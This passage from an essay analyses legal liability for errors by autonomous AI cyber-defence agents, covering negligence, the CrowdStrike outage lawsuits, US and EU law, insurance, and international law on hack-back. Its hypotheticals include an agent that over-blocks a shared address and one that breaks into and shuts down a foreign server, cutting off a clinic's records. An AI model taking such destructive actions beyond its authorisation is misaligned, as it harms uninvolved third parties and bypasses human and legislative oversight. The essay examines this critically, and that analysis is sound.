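A foreseeable harm can also be nobody's fault. Even if the provider had taken every reasonable precaution, it would still have missed some shared addresses. In the TechRadar opinion piece *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an adviser at the security-training company KnowBe4 similarly distinguishes behaviour that nobody could have foreseen from a foreseeable risk that an organisation controlled badly. The adviser expects investigators to treat excessive permissions as possible evidence of negligence. The piece has no legal authority, and KnowBe4 sells security services.

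Another of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, helps to show who should answer for the errors that remain. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but it raises more false alarms as a result. Matthias thinks that nobody can justly blame the programmer for those false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits. That seems fair when the same patients bear both kinds of error. But a defence agent that blocks too readily protects the pharmacies while harming the courier, who never agreed to the trade-off. Whoever chose that balance has more to answer for than the programmer of the cancer test.

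### Negligence and purely financial loss

A claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and damage that results from the failure. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand gave a rough formula for reasonable care. A party is careless if it skips a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

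Suppose a provider can check whether an address is shared for 10p per block. If 2% of blocks hit shared addresses and each of those blocks costs outsiders £30,000, the expected harm is 0.02 × £30,000, or £600 per block. A provider that skips the check is careless, because the expected harm is 6,000 times the cost of checking.

The courier would probably still lose in an English court, because its loss is purely financial. The best-known example is *Spartan Steel v Martin*, from the early 1970s, in which contractors carelessly cut a power cable and left a nearby factory without electricity for about fourteen hours. The Court of Appeal awarded the factory £768 for the damaged metal in its furnace, including the lost profit on it, but refused £1,767 for four further batches that the factory couldn't start during the power cut. The courier's loss is like the loss on those four batches, because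 none of its property was damaged.

American courts have a similar "economic loss rule", with exceptions that vary between states. Judges worry that without the rule, one careless act could bring claims from an almost unlimited number of people. That worry is reasonable for shared infrastructure, but the rule lets a provider save 10p at an expected cost of £600 to strangers without owing them compensation.

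Contracts divide losses between the provider and its clients, and usually cap what the provider has to pay. The courier never signed one, so the cap doesn't bind it, but it also has no contract to claim under.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how companies and their customers contest losses when a defensive product fails, although it was caused by a faulty update rather than an agent's decision. CrowdStrike told investors that on 19 July it released a configuration update for Falcon, its security software, and that the update crashed Windows machines. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that more than eight million machines crashed.

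The responsibility-gap argument doesn't apply here, since people wrote and released the update. A judge later noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". The case still wasn't easy, because clear blame is not enough to get outsiders compensated.

Delta Air Lines, a CrowdStrike customer, cancelled 7,000 flights and claimed losses of more than $500 million. Its complaint (Delta Air Lines, 2024) lists nine counts, including breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass. In May 2025, Georgia judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the gross negligence and computer trespass claims to continue. According to Gizmodo, she based the negligence ruling on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. Delta's trespass claim alleged that it had opted out of automatic updates but received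 this one anyway.

Accounts of the ruling differ on whether any fraud claim survived. Transportation Today reports that the judge dismissed the fraud claims outright, while FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports that a limited one survived. The judge's words, as Transportation Today quotes them, fit the second account better. They reject the claim for statements made before 30 June 2022, the date of the companies' contract, which leaves room for a claim about later statements. The ruling decided only which allegations would support a claim if Delta proved them.

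The main dispute may be over how much Delta can recover. The contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any remaining claims to cost the company single-digit millions of dollars, and even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta has a strong reason to argue gross negligence, because courts are often less willing to enforce such a limit when the party it protects was extremely careless. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in the spring of 2026.

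### What the passengers recovered

The passengers were customers of the airlines CrowdStrike defended and had no contract with CrowdStrike that limited their claims. A group of them sued it for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. In a passage quoted by CrowdStrike (2025), the court said it made no difference that the passengers had sued the supplier instead of the airlines.

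The Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026, in an opinion consisting only of the word "affirmed" and a reference to a court rule (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). In June the passengers asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). They were claiming for stress and physical injuries suffered while stranded, so the bar on purely financial loss was not why their suit was dismissed.

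The decision has little bearing on other industries because it rested on airline law, which would not block a patient's suit over an isolated hospital server. The courts never decided whether a security company owes any duty of care to its clients' customers.

Some passengers got help from companies that had not written the update. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports United's account of its own losses. United cancelled more than 1,600 flights, stranding over 200,000 passengers, and spent $20.4 million on their meals, hotels, refunds and travel credits, roughly $100 each. United says the US Department of Transportation had directed it to look after them and warned of penalties of $75,000 per violation.

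A rule that made the nearest company pay regardless of fault helped these passengers more than their lawsuit against the company at fault, but the courier has no such rule to rely on.

### The US law on defensive measures

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 defines a "defensive measure" as any action, device or technique applied to an information system to detect, prevent or mitigate a known or suspected threat. This covers much of what a defence agent does, but the definition excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" the system of someone who has not consented to it.

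If the invented case had taken place in the United States, the block would probably have counted as a defensive measure, even though it harmed the courier's business, because the agent blocked traffic at its clients' own firewalls and never touched the courier's systems. Breaking into the hijacked website and shutting it down would not have met the definition.

The Act permits a company to operate defensive measures on its own systems, and on another organisation's with written consent. Its express protection from lawsuits covers monitoring systems and sharing information about threats, but not operating a defensive measure. The provider might therefore be protected for telling 300 clients about the address but not for blocking it. It could still argue that the Act's permission defeats the courier's claim.

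As of 5 December 2026, the Act is in force under a stopgap law that extends it until 11 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech to any long renewal. If the Act lapses, it will still protect what companies did while it was in force.

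### The EU's AI Act and product liability rules

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These systems include AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. Recital 55 excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from this category, so a defence agent at a water company may fall outside it. The recital is part of the Act's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them.

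This exclusion depends on the agent's purpose, so it would seem to cover an agent whose mistaken isolation stops a pump. An agent that also managed the pumps would no longer be solely for cybersecurity. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act regulates companies and gives the people they harm no right to damages, so the courier could not use it to claim compensation in any case. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

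The revised Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation without having to prove fault. It treats software as a product, however the supplier delivers it, and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. One wrong block by a defence agent would not prove a defect, and courts will have to decide what error rate people are entitled to expect.

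| Harm from a containment error | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after an agent isolates the records server | Yes |
| A family's photographs that an agent wipes from a home computer | Yes |
| A company's business files | No, it leaves out data that people use for professional purposes |
| The courier's lost orders | No, purely financial loss is not enough |

The agent's developer counts as the manufacturer. The model's developer could also be liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. The provider might be treated like a manufacturer if it sold the agent under its own name. These companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured patient.

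The directive also helps claimants with evidence, which matters when four companies each hold part of it. A court can order a company to disclose what it has, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A patient who can't prove a defect because the system is very complex may need to show only that one was likely. These rules help only claimants whose loss the directive covers, and most of the harm from a blocked address is lost business income, which it does not cover.

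### Strict liability

One way to help the courier would be to make providers pay for outsiders' losses even when the providers were not careless. Providers are a sensible choice because they have the most control over how far a block spreads and how long it lasts, and they can pass the cost on to the clients who benefit.

Strict liability could improve an agent's decisions as well as compensate people. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the password guessing will lead to a break-in, which would cost the pharmacies £40,000 and patients another £30,000 that the pharmacies would never have to pay. Blocking the address would cost the pharmacies £1,000 in missed deliveries and the 59 firms £30,000.

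| Whose losses count | Damage that the block prevents, on average | Cost of the block | Worth blocking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacies | £20,000 | £1,000 | Yes |
| The pharmacies and the 59 firms | £20,000 | £31,000 | No |
| The pharmacies, the 59 firms and the patients | £35,000 | £31,000 | Yes |

Today the agent's decision follows the first row, so it blocks. Strict liability for containment would make the provider use the second row and give it a reason to look for a narrower response, such as refusing only sign-in attempts from that address. But if no narrower response is available, the third row is the right one to use, and the provider would still hold back. A law that imposes liability for harmful containment but not for harm from missed attacks can lead agents to contain too little.

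Another objection, made by a commentator in Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, is that suppliers would probably charge more for their services if they were liable for airline disruption. That is probably true, but the losses occur whether or not suppliers are liable, and at present the courier pays for part of the pharmacies' protection. The objection is stronger if higher prices lead small clinics to go without protection.

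### Insurance

Insurers can pay people without deciding who was to blame. United had up to $200 million of cover for losses above $50 million. According to its complaint, seven insurers paid their full limits, starting with the company that sold the first layer of cover.

An eighth insurer, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share and asked a court to rule that it owes nothing. According to *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026), Homesite regards the claim as double recovery. United then sued Homesite in July 2026, two years after the outage. Unlike an airline, a courier that has lost £12,000 probably can't afford to fight over the wording of a policy.

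Critics also worry that insured companies take less care. CrowdStrike's offers to settle with some customers were too small to affect its accounts, and it expects insurance to cover them entirely. Still, figures in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* and its later filing add up to about $196 million in expenses from the outage and related matters by April 2026, after insurance. At least part of that went to lawyers and other advisers.

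Defence agents are also difficult to insure because one mistake can lead to many claims at once. Insurers can cover house fires cheaply because few houses burn on the same day. An agent that makes the same mistake for 300 clients at once produces 300 claims, and a mistake by a model used in many suppliers' agents could produce far more.

### Compensation funds

A fund would collect a levy from every provider and pay outsiders who can show that an agent blocked them and that they suffered a loss. Claimants would not have to prove fault or work out which of four companies to sue. The United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries in roughly this way since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose.

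For the invented provider, twenty shared-address blocks a month at £30,000 each would cost the fund £600,000. If the 300 clients have 200 machines each, the levy would be £10 per machine per month, which is high enough to make the scheme unpopular. If the 10p lookup prevented 95% of those blocks, the levy would fall to 50p.

Under a flat levy, careful and careless providers would owe the same, so none would have a reason to pay for the lookup. The fund would therefore have to charge each provider according to the claims it causes, as car insurers do. It would also have to check that claimants lost the orders they say they did, and smaller businesses may have little proof.

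None of these schemes helps people who never find out that an agent cut them off. The courier saw only that orders had stopped. Records of which company holds each internet address are public, so the agent could automatically send the hosting company a notice with the provider's name, the time of the block and a phone number. If blocks also expired after an hour unless a person renewed them, the 59 firms would have lost about £470 instead of £30,000, assuming losses built up evenly.

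## When containment crosses a border

The agent in the courier example changed only its clients' firewalls. Even if the blocked server had been in another country, the dispute over the courier's loss would still have been between businesses. It could have become a dispute between governments if a state agency's software had broken into the server and switched it off.

Passive defence stays inside the defended network, while active defence acts outside it and includes hacking back, which means striking back at the source of an attack. Haataja (2024) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force, Self-Defence* that a state may use autonomous software to block malicious traffic from abroad, because doing so exercises its power over its own infrastructure. Foreign businesses may lose money, but a state rarely owes other countries a connection to its networks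 unless a treaty guarantees access. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, treats even a block on all communications from another country as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

Suppose an agency in country A runs an agent that protects the national power grid. Someone attacks the grid's control systems through a rented server in country B. The agent blocks the server's traffic, then breaks into the server and shuts it down. The server also holds a clinic's patient records, so the clinic's staff can't open them for a day.

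Lawyers would use five terms to judge the shutdown.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to a state | Treating an act as the state's own, for instance because one of its agencies carried it out | An army unit's software deletes files abroad, so its state answers for the deletion |
| Sovereignty | A state's authority over its territory, including the computers there | One state wrecks a computer in another without consent |
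| Countermeasure | An otherwise unlawful act that presses another state to stop breaking the law or repair the harm | A state disables a server that a foreign army is using to attack it |
| Necessity | A plea that an otherwise unlawful act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger | A state shuts down a foreign server that is about to cut off a city's power |
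| Due diligence | A duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states that one knows is coming from one's territory | Police seize an attack server after another government reports it |

States disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace or only good practice.

### Who answers for the agent

Country A is responsible for the shutdown because its agency ran the agent. Schmitt (2020) argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that attribution doesn't depend on whether the agency could have foreseen what its software would do. Haataja likewise treats the software as a tool of the state that uses it. The responsibility-gap argument is about personal blame, so country A can't use it as a defence.

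If a private security company had run the agent, country A would generally be responsible for the shutdown only if the company had acted on the country's instructions or under its direction or control. Otherwise, the break-in might be a crime under national law, but it would not normally be a breach of international law.

Intent matters for one of the rules that country A might have broken. The rule against intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide, such as its elections. Country A wanted to stop an attack, not to change country B's health policy, so it didn't break this rule. But a state can violate sovereignty, or the ban on using force, without meaning to.

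### Is sovereignty a rule that a state can break?

Most governments that have published a position say that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty even if it breaks no other rule. Britain disagrees, and its attorney general argued in 2018 that sovereignty, though a fundamental principle, does not imply a specific ban on entering another state's networks. On this view, country B would have to show that the shutdown was coercive intervention or a use of force.

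Governments that accept the rule disagree about how much harm is needed to break it. The table shows how each position would apply if country B held it.

| Position | Was the one-day shutdown unlawful? |
|---|---|
| Britain: there is no separate rule | Probably not |
| France: any cyberattack by a state on its systems is a breach | Yes, from the break-in onwards |
| New Zealand: there is a rule, but not every intrusion breaks it | It depends on the effects |
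| Prevailing view, according to Schmitt: permanent loss of function is enough | Unclear, because the loss was temporary |

The African Union's 2024 common position is close to France's, since it treats any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure in another state's territory as unlawful. According to Haataja, the United States has moved away from the British view, which a 2017 Defense Department memorandum had supported.

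Schmitt thinks treaties, court decisions and state practice support the view that a rule exists, and suspects that many governments avoid France's version because it would restrict their own operations. Under the British view, country B has no legal complaint about many harmful shutdowns. That view also limits how country A can respond to intrusions, because a state can take countermeasures only against an unlawful act. If someone else's low-level intrusion breaks no rule, country A can't cite it to justify hacking back.

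Some facts could decide the case even if this dispute remains unresolved. Most states that accept the rule agree that an operation breaks it if it physically harms people in the other country, as might happen if the clinic's doctors couldn't check a patient's allergies. Schmitt also counts enforcing the law on another state's territory without its consent as a violation in itself, so a shutdown by country A's police could be unlawful even if it caused no damage.

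### Could country A justify the shutdown?

If the attackers worked for the army of country C, country A could take countermeasures against country C, but this would not excuse violating country B's sovereignty. If the attackers were criminals working for no government, there might be no state to take countermeasures against.

Due diligence offers one way to address this problem. If country B knew about the attack and did nothing reasonable to stop it, country A could respond to that failure. But country B can hardly have failed to act on a warning that arrived two seconds earlier. The agent would have to report the server and wait, losing the speed that was the reason for using an agent.

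The rules on state responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, also normally require an injured state to call on the other state to stop, notify it of planned countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The rules allow urgent countermeasures without notice. Schmitt thinks this could permit an automatic response if the state can show why it had to act without warning. Stroppa reads the exception more narrowly, as removing the duty to give notice but not the duty to first call on the other state to stop.

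Necessity fits the case better because country A doesn't need to know who the attackers are, and a power grid is plainly an essential interest. But the plea requires the shutdown to have been the only way to protect the grid, so it fails if the agent's earlier block on the server's traffic was working. It also fails if the shutdown seriously impaired an essential interest of country B. Cutting off one clinic's records for a day probably wouldn't meet that test, but cutting off the records of every hospital in the country probably would. An agent that hadn't checked what else was on the server couldn't distinguish between these cases.

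Self-defence is unlikely to help. It requires an armed attack, and according to Stroppa, no state had publicly described a cyber operation as one.

### Can software judge necessity and proportionality?

Stroppa argues that an autonomous agent can't make the legal judgements needed to justify a response that crosses a border. Identifying the state behind an attack may require evidence that isn't on any computer, such as a report from a human source. Judging proportionality means weighing the effects of the response against the injury suffered and the seriousness of the breach. To plead necessity, a government has to decide which of its interests are essential, and France has said that invoking the plea is a political decision to be made case by case.

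Stroppa's claim that nobody can encode qualitative assessment in a program is dated, because a language model can now read an intelligence report and draft an assessment of proportionality. That assessment might be poor, given how often models in OpenSec contained healthy machines. The point about political decisions is stronger because it would hold even if the software were very accurate. Country A's ministers might reasonably refuse to let any software decide that protecting the grid is worth a quarrel with country B.

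Haataja leaves more room for autonomy, arguing that an automatic response could be lawful in principle if the defending state had authorised it and the software could identify the responsible state, recognise an armed attack and keep its response necessary and proportionate. Engineers could program some of these thresholds in advance, but Haataja doubts they could program the political and strategic ones.

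These judgements also compound. Suppose an agent has to be right about four things, namely that the attack was unlawful, which state was responsible, what response was proportionate and whether a third country would suffer. If it gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the time. Nearly one response in five would rest on at least one error.

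Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, another article from the project behind the volume, worries more about victims who respond too late. Margulies would give them some leeway on proportionality if they take four kinds of precaution:

- map the adversary's networks beforehand;
- have more than one system check the response;
- help to repair any damage;
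- review the agent's performance regularly.

In the clinic case, the first precaution might have revealed the patient records, and the fourth might have stopped the agency from repeating the mistake. But under France's view, mapping foreign servers could violate sovereignty many times before any attack began. Margulies also accepts that a duty to take these precautions before a countermeasure is partly a proposal for what the law should become.

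Stroppa would let software act alone only where its response is clearly lawful, such as slowing an attacker's traffic or watching the attacker through a decoy on the state's own network. Under that rule, the agent in the example would have blocked the server at 3 a.m. and left the decision about a shutdown to a person.

### When the agent picks the wrong server

Attackers often disguise where an attack comes from. Suppose the agent had misread a forged trail and shut down an uninvolved server in country D. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding guide to the law on cyber operations, agreed, but a minority would excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. The experts did accept that excuse for self-defence,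 because failing to answer an armed attack can have extremely serious consequences.

Schmitt sides with the majority on countermeasures, because excusing a reasonable mistake would leave country D to bear the harm from an error it had no part in. Schmitt adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sensible it is for that state to bear the risk. This argument is persuasive for autonomous agents, since the opposite rule would favour governments that chose software whose errors they couldn't predict.

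Country D would therefore be better placed than the courier, because it wouldn't have to prove carelessness. But it would still have to show that country A was responsible and that the effects were serious enough to violate its sovereignty. The claim would also belong to country D, so the server's owner would depend on a government that might prefer not to pursue it.

### Legislatures and operations that take seconds

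In many democracies, the legislature has a say in when the government uses force abroad. Deeks (2020) argues in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* that autonomous operations will weaken that control, which was already limited.

Legislators may not know that a system exists or understand its risks, and the US Congress struggled for months to see a classified policy on how officials approve offensive cyber operations. An exchange that lasts seconds leaves no time to consult a legislature. Many existing legal triggers also depend on sending troops, which a cyber operation doesn't involve. Afterwards, journalists have no battlefield to visit, and legislators may be unable to reconstruct what the software did.

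Two countries could drift into a conflict that neither government chose. Deeks compares this to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs interact in ways nobody planned, and notes that a third country might provoke such a conflict on purpose.

Deeks raises most of the following replies. Some scholars point out that cyber operations have rarely escalated so far, though this record comes mostly from operations that people controlled. Governments could respond to sudden attacks without a legislative vote long before they had autonomous software, and defence inside a state's own network barely affects the legislature's powers. The most useful reply is that people have to design an autonomous system before it acts, so legislators, diplomats and lawyers have time to set its limits, which they would not have during an emergency.

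An American law passed in 2018 shows how such limits might work. It allows the military to disrupt systematic cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, and requires a report to the congressional defence committees within 48 hours. An agent could rely on this authority only if it could identify the attacker, although Deeks notes that a president might claim a constitutional power to act anyway. Naming four countries may also tempt others to make their attacks look as if they came from one of the four.

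Deeks wants legislatures to decide in advance where autonomous tools may operate, against whom and with what effects, and to require hard stops on escalation. Such rules would be more effective than a report two days later for an agent that acts in seconds. Country A's parliament could, for example, forbid the agent from shutting down any foreign server without a person's approval.

### National laws on active defence

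Governments have said a good deal about cyber operations, but Haataja found in 2024 that states generally had no public policy on autonomous cyber capabilities. The US directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes cyber systems. Many states accept countermeasures in cyberspace, and some, including Britain, reject an absolute duty to warn first. These positions make a fast response easier to justify, but they don't settle whether software may choose the response by itself.

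Japan's parliament passed two active cyber-defence laws in May 2025, and the government planned to bring them fully into operation by 2027. They let the government analyse certain communications data for signs of attack, and let designated police officers and the Self-Defence Forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. An independent commission must approve such an operation beforehand, but if there is no time, the officers notify it afterwards.

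The laws give these powers to people and do not seem to provide for software that acts on its own. If the server may be abroad, the officers must also consult the foreign minister before acting. An agent that disabled the clinic's server within seconds would leave no time for this consultation.
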